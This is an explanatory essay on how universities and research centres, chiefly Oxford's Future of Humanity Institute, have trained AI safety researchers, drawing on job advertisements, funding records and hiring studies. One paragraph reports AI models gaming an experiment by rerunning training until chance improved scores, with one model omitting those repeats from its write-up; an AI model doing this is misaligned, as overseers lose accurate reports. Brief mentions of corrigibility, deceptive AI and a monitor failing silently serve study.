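# Training AI Safety Researchers in Universities

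## AI safety and graduate training in 2015

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Long-term AI safety, a phrase common around 2015, means research on preventing severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including the loss of human control over them. Universities train researchers in most subjects through master's and doctoral programmes, but donors were paying for AI safety research, and universities were advertising jobs in it, before any university is known to have offered a degree in it. People in the field still disagree about whether a degree is a good way to train researchers.

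AI safety was a subject of study before there were jobs in it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, traces it back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported that many of the people it coached hoped to study how to stop superintelligent machines from doing harm their creators never intended. The charity called this field "AI risk research".

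### What the research is about

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2015, Long Ouyang won a grant to work on a modest version of this problem, which arises in software that writes programs on request. The user describes a goal, perhaps with a few examples, and the software searches for programs that fit the description. If asked for a word that starts with the letter a, it might return just "a", which satisfies the request but is not what almost any user would want. A human listener would have understood the purpose of the request. Ouyang described such software as "truthful rather than helpful" in a project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

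The gap between request and purpose matters little for a one-letter word, but the long-term worry is that the same gap could appear in a system that can make plans, act on them and perhaps resist repair. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, because it would no longer pursue the original goal after the change. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called an agent without this incentive "corrigible". In 2015 they had toy models of such an agent, and they won a grant to improve them.

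The Future of Life Institute, the Boston nonprofit that awarded both grants, also gave prospective applicants *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey divides the computer science into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against unauthorised people, and control ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). Ouyang's "a" is a failure of validity, and corrigibility belongs under control. All four headings appear among the short-term priorities, which concern things like self-driving cars and automated trading, and again among the long-term ones, which concern whether an AI system's goals stay stable and how to contain software that might intend to deceive its operators. A student could therefore write a thesis on the verification of AI systems in 2015 without working on long-term AI safety, so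 any count of the field's students depends a good deal on which research the counter includes.

### Doctorates and research centres

A doctorate, called a PhD at most universities and a DPhil at Oxford, is a research degree that takes roughly three to six years. A single department, such as computer science or philosophy, usually decides whom to admit. Many American departments close applications in December for a start the following autumn, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a guide for junior AI safety researchers.

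Each doctoral student works under a supervisor (called an advisor in the United States), an academic who directs the student's research. In Britain an applicant normally needs a willing supervisor before the department makes an offer, whereas American students often settle on one after they arrive. The student also needs funding for fees and living costs, which may come from the university, a government research council, a charity or the supervisor's own grants, and many students teach for part of it. The student then writes a thesis, a long piece of original research. In Britain, examiners, typically one from the student's university and one from outside, hold a private oral examination and then decide whether the thesis passes. In the United States, a committee that normally includes the advisor decides.

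Almost every stage of graduate training needs an established academic who knows the subject and thinks it worth a degree, and a new field has few such people. The shortage also affects what students learn, since much of it isn't in textbooks. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* recommends that doctoral students learn to predict the judgement of their advisor, and of as many other good researchers as possible, until their own judgement starts to differ. This is hard in a department where nobody has developed any judgement about the subject yet.

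A research centre is a university unit that employs researchers but usually cannot admit students or award degrees itself. In April 2015, Dewey shared an advertisement for a Research Fellow in Artificial Intelligence Safety at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (*Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*, 2015). The fellow would work full time for two years on a salary between £30,434 and £37,394, and would leave with experience and publications but no degree. Such centres mostly hire people whom a department has already trained. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge advertised that autumn, it expected candidates normally to hold a PhD in a relevant field or have equivalent experience (*Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*). Funding a research centre immediately raises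 the demand for people with doctorates, but it adds to the supply only if a department also takes on students.

### The appeal to lurkers

Around the end of 2015, the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, carried a short online appeal for job candidates. *If you're an "AI safety lurker," now would be a good time* urged people who followed online discussions of AI safety without joining in to come forward. The author wrote that new funding had led to job openings at Oxford, with more to come at Cambridge, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Strong candidates were hard to find because "universities haven't yet begun to train a steady flow of new experts". No long-term AI safety programme for graduate students existed anywhere in the world. People the author had talked to, some of them at Oxford, expected trouble filling the posts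 from candidates they already knew, and Oxford had already readvertised one position after finding nobody suitable.

The repost has no byline or date, but its author was probably Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director until June 2015. MIRI's January 2016 newsletter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news* (2016), credits him with publicising AI safety jobs at FHI that closed on 6 January. The openings in the appeal also match announcements from December 2015, so it most likely dates from that month or the first days of January. If Muehlhauser wrote it, the author knew the field about as well as anyone but was also an interested party. He had moved to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose Open Philanthropy Project had helped to pay for the 2015 grants, and anyone writing a recruiting notice has reason to stress how badly recruits are needed.

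The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s December newsletter is live* lists the jobs. Three were research posts at a new joint centre of Oxford and Cambridge: one in machine learning and the control problem, one in policy and the governance of emerging technology, and one in general AI strategy. FHI also wanted a fellow to study AI risk and ethics. The newsletter also reports that Cambridge was setting up a $15 million centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial. This explains the other universities on the appeal's list.

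Others were making the same complaint about people and money. Among them were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. On 14 December, their bulletin, the *EA Newsletter* (2015), pointed its 6,522 subscribers to the FHI jobs and to an argument by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that the movement lacked talent more than funds. Todd's argument was about the whole movement, of which AI was one part, but it fits AI safety, which had just received more money than ever before.

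### Where the money came from

There was very little AI safety research before 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) estimated that MIRI and FHI each ran on about $1 million a year. MIRI was not part of any university. In a fundraising text on MIRI's page *New paper*, its staff described it as the only organisation specialising in long-term technical AI safety research.

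From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers wanted a frank discussion about which research would help keep AI beneficial, so they kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An open letter calling for such research followed the same month. Its signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, as well as the founders of DeepMind, Google's London AI company. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said he pledged $10 million because of this agreement among researchers. Six months after the conference, MIRI's head, who had taken part, predicted in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that some people would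 come to see it as the birthplace of AI alignment as a field.

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals and received roughly 300. The count is "nearly 300" in its press release and "over 300" in its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). On 1 July, the institute named 37 winning teams.

Published figures for the 37 teams' funding differ because they count different things. Musk pledged $10 million for the whole programme, and the institute set aside $6 million of it for this first round. Open Philanthropy reviewed the proposals, concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded, and added $1,186,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The planned total of $7,186,000 is the "about $7 million" in the July announcements, which Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, described as money the institute intended to award over the next three years. The $11 million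 in the press release's headline includes another $4 million that the institute was holding back for whichever areas turned out best.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page from after the programme had ended, gives a lower figure of $6.5 million, awarded to "37 researchers" in the first round. The institute probably planned to award $7 million and ended up awarding $6.5 million, though its accounts do not settle this. The later total may instead leave out four grants for conferences and education, which came to $448,807 and would account for most of the difference. However, the page still lists a Washington summit on AI and the future of work that looks very much like one of the four.

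The largest award, $1.5 million, went to the joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the amount as £1 million and also reports that FHI had positions open for computer scientists, machine learning researchers and policy analysts. The conference therefore led, through Musk's pledge, to some of the posts in the December appeal. The jobs expected at Imperial and Berkeley came from the Leverhulme money and would presumably have been created anyway.

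The other 36 awards averaged a little under $160,000, for projects of up to three years. A professor could use this money to support a doctoral student, but most American doctorates take longer than three years, and the scheme offered nothing for founding a course or a degree. The four conference and education grants came closest to that. Two paid for meetings, one on the control of autonomous machines and one on the future of work. The third paid for training in "rationality skills" for AI researchers, and the fourth for a summer programme for secondary school students.

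On the advice of expert reviewers, the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long application forms were part of the reason. It thought this might also help explain why deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. This gap turned out to matter for training, because deep learning is the technique behind every leading AI model of 2026, and a student who wanted to work on the safety of such systems needed a supervisor who knew it.

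### Who was already working on it

The appeal was very probably right that no university had a degree programme in AI safety, though students could still have written theses on the subject. Nobody can prove that no such degree existed in any country, but the appeal's author was well placed to have heard of one, and no counter-example has surfaced. The lack of funding also makes such a degree unlikely. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 grants as the first that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety, and a university would have had little reason to build a degree on a subject for which its staff could hardly win a grant.

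Several people involved in AI safety in 2015 were doctoral students or had come from doctoral study. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the summer programme funded by one of the education grants, was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford under Percy Liang. Liang also had a grant, for work on AI systems that can detect when the assumptions behind their training no longer hold. Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, won funding to study systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted without asking the overseer each time. Ramana Kumar, whose doctorate at Cambridge was on using computers to check mathematical proofs, had a grant to work on a problem with self-improving agents. Such an agent should rewrite itself only if it can trust the new version, but proofs about an equally capable successor run into paradoxes of self-reference. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the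 Future of Life Institute, was finishing a statistics doctorate at Harvard on models that people can interpret. In Canberra, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University was supervising Tom Everitt, whose thesis would be titled *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*.

There was also work outside computer science. Miles Brundage, a doctoral student studying science and technology policy at Arizona State University, published a review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book on long-term AI risk by FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. According to Brundage (2015), the subject had until then been mostly confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. Doctoral students therefore had little scholarly literature in which to place a thesis. Places to publish were only starting to appear. MIRI reported in July 2015 that AAAI, the leading scientific society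 in AI, had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and that two major conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, would have sessions or workshops on AI safety research for the first time.

The number of potential supervisors was large or small depending on how the field is defined. The grant winners included senior professors with students of their own: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, and Manuela Veloso and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon. Platzer's project was to extend a verification tool that had already been used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system. This was AI safety in the ordinary sense, concerned with cars, aircraft and robots, though a student on the project would have learned methods that long-term work might need. Dietterich's project was closer to long-term work. He wanted AI systems to notice "unknown unknowns", situations their designers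 had not foreseen, and to turn to people for help. In 2015, very few professors could have supervised a thesis on the survey's long-term questions, such as goal stability, containment and corrigibility.

Part of the reason was alignment's poor reputation among academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The grants may have improved alignment's reputation a little. In 2017, Open Philanthropy believed the grants had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety and had made the subject look more legitimate, though it was unsure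 how large these benefits were.

A student in 2015 could therefore do a doctorate on long-term AI safety, given a tolerant supervisor and a thesis topic that an existing department would recognise. Steinhardt and Krakovna managed something close to this. But such arrangements do not produce the steady flow of researchers that the appeal's author found lacking, because each depends on a particular student finding a particular professor.

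It is less clear that the missing degree explains Oxford's unfilled job. Whether or not FHI's fellowship of April 2015 was the post that Oxford advertised twice, its terms are a fair guide to what such posts offered. A machine learning researcher good enough to get the fellowship could have earned several times as much at a technology company, with no two-year limit. The lower pay and short contract would put off trained researchers however many the universities produced. One failed search is not enough to show whether the job went unfilled because too few people had the training or because the terms were poor.

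The employers were also unsure what training they wanted. Sandberg (2015), in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, shared the December advertisement for four researchers, whose backgrounds "could include computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy, and/or philosophy". According to a longer version on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, one of the four would judge which emerging technologies could affect the course of AI and relate that judgement to wider questions of strategy. This post required outstanding analytical ability, but "the academic background of the post-holder is unspecified".

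## What graduates must be able to do

A department has to decide what graduates of a training programme should be able to do before it can sensibly choose students or teachers. Employers' advertisements are a reasonable place to start. Oxford is a convenient source because FHI advertised there repeatedly in the 2010s and another Oxford group was hiring for AI safety in September 2026. But these are only a handful of posts at one university, and companies hire differently.

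### What Oxford asked for

The table below starts with the four Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) fellowships that closed in January 2016. The technical fellow would work on the "control problem", which is how to keep a highly capable AI system under human control. FHI looked for another technical fellow in 2018 and hired at three grades across all its subjects in 2019.

The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) describes a post in the Department of Engineering Science. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. The researcher would study whether systems that keep learning retain their safety properties as they change.

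| Post | Degree | Publications | Skills and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI technical fellow, 2016 | PhD normally, with exceptions | None specified | Knows the research frontier in universities and industry; can advance work on the control problem; background such as computer science, mathematics or statistics |
| FHI policy fellow, 2016 | PhD normally, with exceptions | None specified | Can assess the effects of future technologies and analyse policy options; background such as economics, political science or risk analysis |
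| FHI strategy fellow, 2016 | PhD normally, with exceptions | None specified | Outstanding analytical ability; background in science, technology or philosophy |
| FHI fellow on decisions about catastrophic risks, 2016 | PhD normally, with exceptions | None specified, but outstanding research or the potential for it | Can combine philosophy, mathematics and/or economics |
| FHI technical fellow, 2018 | Bachelor's and/or master's | Has contributed to papers in machine learning or a close field | Exceptional people from fields such as physics or neuroscience could apply if they had shown an interest in AI safety |
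| FHI researcher, 2019 | First degree | None specified, but evidence of research potential | Can pursue independent projects with little guidance |
| FHI research fellow, 2019 | Bachelor's and/or master's, plus two years of research experience | None specified, but evidence of research potential | Has specialist knowledge; can manage their own research |
| FHI senior research fellow, 2019 | PhD, plus further research experience | Strong record, or equivalent experience outside universities | The best could set up their own teams |
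| Oxford senior researcher, 2026 | PhD in machine learning, computer science or a close field | Strong record at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or at established AI safety venues | Experience in interpretability, model evaluation, continual learning or AI safety; can run large experiments on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) |

The 2026 post is a senior one, and FHI also wanted a PhD for its senior fellows in 2019, so the bar did not necessarily rise from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. FHI was also never very strict about degrees. When a reader of the 2016 advertisement pointed out that MIRI employed researchers without graduate degrees, FHI replied that it did too and amended the text. It told another reader that recruitment had become its biggest bottleneck.

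The larger change is in the experience candidates must already have. FHI would take a strong mathematician who had never worked on AI safety, and in 2018 it promised mentoring to newcomers. The University of Oxford is offering one year, with a possible second, which leaves little time to teach the subject. It wants somebody who has already published in the area and run large experiments. But it does not ask for a degree in AI safety. A doctorate in machine learning is enough, and a candidate could qualify through work on continual learning (how models learn new things without losing old ones) that had nothing to do with safety. A new degree title would therefore not help students with this employer, and it might confuse others.

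### Directions, experiments, teams and policy

The most detailed study of what AI safety employers want is *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), from the training fellowship MATS. Training fellowships are mentored research placements of weeks or months, usually outside universities, that award no degree. The study draws on interviews with 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and interviewees were promised anonymity.

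The study sorts researchers into three rough types. Connectors set research directions. They have original ideas about what could go wrong with AI and turn them into experiments. Paul Christiano is one of the study's examples. Iterators run experiments quickly, learning from each one before starting the next. Amplifiers can do useful research but are best at managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more. Few wanted another Connector, since most small organisations already existed to pursue their founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. University researchers rated Connectors more highly than the other groups did, though they too mainly wanted Iterators.

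Readers of the study raised two good objections to these rankings. One thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. This seems right, and yams and colleagues say they deliberately left out the needs of organisations that did not exist yet. The other reader, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, objected that managers were the team's most important hire and that research engineers mattered more than the study suggested. A co-author replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. If so, a training programme should produce far fewer managers than Iterators, even if teams badly want managers.

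MATS Research followed up with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still wanted Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. This is a forecast by people who hire, and MATS did not formally check how its 2024 findings had held up. Still, a doctoral student who starts in 2026 will finish well after those two years, so a department that trains only fast experimenters is taking a considerable risk.

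The second study also found a different shortage from the one in the 2015 appeal. By late 2025, talented juniors were plentiful, but organisations lacked senior people to supervise them, so they mainly hired those who needed little supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, reaches the same conclusion, although it probably draws partly on MATS's own work. MATS also has a stake, because it asks donors to fund a fellowship and reports that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The shortage of supervisors is still plausible, and it means that a university adds little by producing more beginners and that its graduates must be able to work alone and eventually supervise others.

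Policy work requires a different set of skills. In 2019, FHI recruited for its governance team from subjects as varied as history, law and computer science, and treated familiarity with machine learning as useful but optional. The people MATS Research interviewed in 2025 complained that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how regulators act. They wanted people who could write a memo for a non-expert, work with opponents and accept a partial win. MATS held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so its evidence on governance is more limited.

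### Teaching, supervision and selection

Universities already teach some of this well. Mathematics, statistics and the basics of machine learning suit lectures and problem sets, and MATS Research found that employers still wanted deeper technical training of this kind. A class can also cover how a law passes or what a regulator may do, and students can practise writing memos.

Other abilities seem to come only from doing research near someone who is good at it. The main one is research taste, the ability to pick a promising question, narrow it to a feasible size and know when to drop it. Employers told MATS that this was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators acquire it by running many experiments while following the field's debates, and Connectors by arguing with experienced people over a long period. Policy work also requires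 tacit skills, such as knowing when to make a proposal or whom to call first, which students learn by spending months in a government office.

Universities cannot teach some skills. Companies with frontier models, the most capable models of their time, employ people to build safety measures into products without making the products worse at anything else. MATS Research reports that nobody can study this outside those companies, which mostly fill the jobs with their own engineers. A department can at least have its students work together on one large codebase, as MATS recommends for its own fellows.

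Training may matter less than choosing the right people. yams and colleagues admit that selection accounts for much of the program's results at MATS, whose research phase lasted ten weeks, and that taking applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable than teaching even a fast learner from scratch. This is the opinion of people who do the selecting, and it may not hold for a doctorate, which lasts at least three years. Neither study compared similar people with and without the training.

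How well selection could work depends on the type of researcher. Selectors can judge an Iterator fairly well from past papers, code and timed programming tests. For Connectors, the interviewees of 2024 agreed most widely on having several experts talk with the person at length, usually over some weeks, though a few thought that measures of general intelligence or programming tests would be enough. A doctoral admissions committee can't do this with a file and an interview, but a department that first teaches applicants in a master's course could, because its staff would know them. In 2019, FHI tried a less demanding method. It asked every applicant for a research idea in the cover letter, then asked the more promising ones for a proposal of up to 1,000 words, a paper and a timed test.

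### When models write the code

In 2015, programming would have been high on any list of skills graduates needed. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites Anthropic's share prospectus for a September figure of over 90%.

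The figures for code volume are harder to interpret. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the prospectus puts the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company has not explained what it counts as a contribution in the prospectus, and it had already warned that the factor of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

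Research is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and takes part in more than 90%. Claude does none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for outsiders to follow the change, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact number.

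One Anthropic experiment compared human researchers with Claude agents on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Students whose main skill is running well-defined experiments now compete with AI agents that can do this work very cheaply.

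Models do worse when nobody has defined the experiment for them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal running times. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Sol omitted the repeats from its write-up. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still failed to match it fully.

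Other evidence fits this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) uses two case studies to argue that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected AI to automate engineering before the generation of ideas, and so far they have been right.

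A graduate therefore needs to be good at choosing problems and at catching false results. Catching false results is a fairly concrete skill that a course can teach. Someone checking Sol's work would have to count all the training runs, including those missing from the write-up, repeat the comparison with new random starting points, adjust for running time, and know the literature well enough to recognise an old method under a new name. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks, each with a score from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. Epoch calls the list a first attempt, but a department could use it to decide which tasks to stop drilling students in.

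Students may still need to learn to program. MATS Research heard that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, likewise found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Neither finding shows whether these experts needed years of writing code by hand or whether years of any serious work with code would have been enough. Until somebody finds out, the cautious choice is to make students write and debug a good deal of code themselves before they delegate that work to AI.

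Research taste may not stay a human speciality either. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked moments where the human did badly, but the improvement in five months is a reason not to build a whole degree around taste.

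### From an advertisement to a list

Oxford's 2026 post can illustrate how to turn an employer's wishes into aims for a programme. Oxford does not specify a number of papers, so the "several" below is a guess at what a strong record means.

| Oxford's requirement | What the graduate must have done |
|---|---|
| A PhD in machine learning, computer science or a close field | Written a thesis that examiners in one of those fields accepted |
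| Research experience in one of the four areas | Taken at least one project in that area from a question to a result |
| A strong publication record | Been a main author of several accepted papers, and answered reviewers' objections |
| The ability to design, run and make sense of large experiments | Planned a series of training runs within a compute budget, carried them out, and explained a result that did not fit |
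| A statement of past experience and future plans | Chosen a research question without a supervisor's help, and defended the choice |
| Two referees | Worked closely with two researchers who can describe that work in detail |

Employers told MATS Research that ordinary academic references were nearly worthless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but that they trusted a detailed judgement from an AI safety researcher they knew. A student whose supervisor is unknown in the field should therefore spend some time working with a researcher who is known in it.

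A single thesis project could cover most of the table. Suppose a student takes an openly available model that refuses dangerous requests and trains it further, in stages, on medical texts. Before the first stage, the student measures how often the model refuses and looks for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. If suppressing that pattern makes refusals drop, and suppressing a random pattern doesn't, the model probably relies on the original pattern to refuse. The student repeats both measurements after every stage, and repeats the whole series from several random starting points. The model might keep refusing even after it no longer relies on the original pattern, in which case a safety monitor that tracked the pattern would fail without any outward sign. An AI agent could write nearly all the code, but the student would still have to decide what counts as a refusal,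 and whether a change between stages is larger than the differences between repeated runs.

A table based on FHI's 2016 policy post would look very different. A graduate prepared for that post would have assessed a technology's likely effects, compared ways for a government to respond and, judging by what employers said in 2025, spent some months in a government office. The two lists overlap so little that a small department would do better to pick one than to put every student through both.

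## Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge

In 2015, a donor who wanted a British university to train AI safety researchers would probably have approached a research centre first, because the centres had people working on the subject full time. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Both were outside their university's computer science department, and neither could award a degree.

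The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) tried to train people, and the attempt is fairly well documented. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) tells the institute's history. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and took comments from former colleagues, but he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

### An institute inside philosophy

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. The first money came from James Martin, a technology writer whose gifts also set up an interdisciplinary school at Oxford. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and shared offices with a centre for practical ethics. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

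For the first few years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They took on some less relevant work to pay the bills. They also felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as research, partly because the panels that appointed new staff included academics from outside the institute.

AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009, Bostrom began a book about risks to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, several years before the 2015 grants. A philosophy faculty was a reasonable home for the subject at the time, because much of the work consisted of arguments about what a very capable agent would do, which did not require a large computing budget.

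FHI's place in the philosophy faculty was a bigger problem for training. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people in disciplines that belonged to other faculties. A student who wants to learn machine learning research needs a senior researcher in the field, and FHI could hire junior ones far more easily than a professor.

### Two years on a salary

By 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had plenty of job applicants, but Sandberg and his colleagues often found them too attached to narrow topics and not curious enough about other people's research. FHI therefore started the Research Scholars Programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt. In the launch notice, FHI offered around six two-year salaried posts, probably starting in October 2018.

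The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page describes the scheme as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". Scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. Up to four times a year, they could choose a small project and spend six weeks on it under a supervisor. In the second year, they spent three to six months on a larger project that was meant to produce something useful. Each scholar met a personal advisor every fortnight and had a quarterly review from a board the scholar had chosen.

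The six-week projects seem like a good way to develop research taste, because a scholar could try several questions in a year, while a doctoral student may spend that year on one. But a board the scholar picked is a weaker check than a thesis examination. The programme was also a better fit for people who wanted to set research directions than for those who wanted to become fast, reliable experimenters. FHI discouraged applicants who preferred detailed management and advised those who already knew what they wanted to work on to consider a PhD. Scholars did not have to work on AI and could spend much of their time running workshops, advising governments or doing other non-research work.

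FHI ran the selection itself. Applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects they thought valuable, then described two of the projects in more detail, including their biggest worries about each. The best applicants did a trial task and an interview. FHI expected most successful candidates to have a technical background but did not strictly require one, and people could apply in the middle of a degree.

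The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could choose its scholars without asking an admissions committee, but it needed the Faculty of Philosophy to employ them. *Senior Research Scholar*, FHI's job description for the more experienced grade, advertises a post in the faculty at £32,236 to £36,609 a year.

Some of the scholars' work mattered to AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper that some of them helped to write, describes how training could produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Other scholars helped to write a guide for AI researchers who had to describe the social impact of their papers, and a study of which government measures slowed the spread of Covid-19. FHI picked these as work it was proud of, so they are a better guide to the programme's range than to what a typical scholar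 achieved.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the first ten scholars to leave its research scholars programme, apparently in 2020. Three stayed at the institute: Chris van Merwijk joined the AI safety team, Cassidy Nelson continued to help lead the biotechnology team, and Max Daniel became the programme's project manager. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer for an Oxford doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines, with funding from a British research council and DeepMind. The other four moved on to an analyst's job in emerging technology, a research post in AI ethics, a master's degree in economics and a new research organisation.

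Only van Merwijk was certainly going into a technical AI safety job, though Bajgar's doctorate could have led to one. Four of the eight were also starting or finishing a degree, so for them the programme came before or alongside a degree rather than replacing it.

### How a scholarship holder got a degree

FHI's other new scheme did lead to a degree, but students had to take it through a university department. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* announced up to eight scholarships for DPhil students starting in the 2019–20 academic year.

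A student who wanted to write a computer science thesis on how to build an AI system that accepts correction would apply to the Department of Computer Science by the usual January deadline, without having to mention FHI. The department decided whether to offer a place and could then recommend the student to FHI, which invited recommended candidates to submit a second application and chose the winners. A winner became an ordinary doctoral student of the department. Examiners would judge the thesis as computer science, and the University of Oxford would award the DPhil.

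According to *Future of Humanity Institute DPhil Scholarships for Home/EU or Overseas Students* (2018), a copy of the announcement on a scholarships blog, FHI would pay all university fees and at least £19,000 a year for living costs for the length of the course. Students would also get a desk at FHI, access to its seminars and mentoring from its researchers. Their supervisors did not need to be connected with the institute. A student who feared being overlooked could register with FHI, which would then ask the department whether a recommendation was appropriate.

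The procedure may have become simpler later. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI* does not mention a recommendation. It tells students to apply first for a DPhil and then for the scholarship, so the department still decided first.

The scholarships worked around FHI's lack of powers. Students could come from any of 70 doctoral programmes, and no university committee had to approve a new degree. According to Sandberg, scholarship holders came from subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. But FHI could choose only from people whom a department already wanted, so it could not help a promising applicant whom computer science had turned down. It also could not provide a main supervisor who knew AI safety if the department had none.

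The scholarships were also not specifically for AI safety. FHI had only a "weak preference" for its existing research areas, which included AI safety, so a year's group might have had several AI safety students or none.

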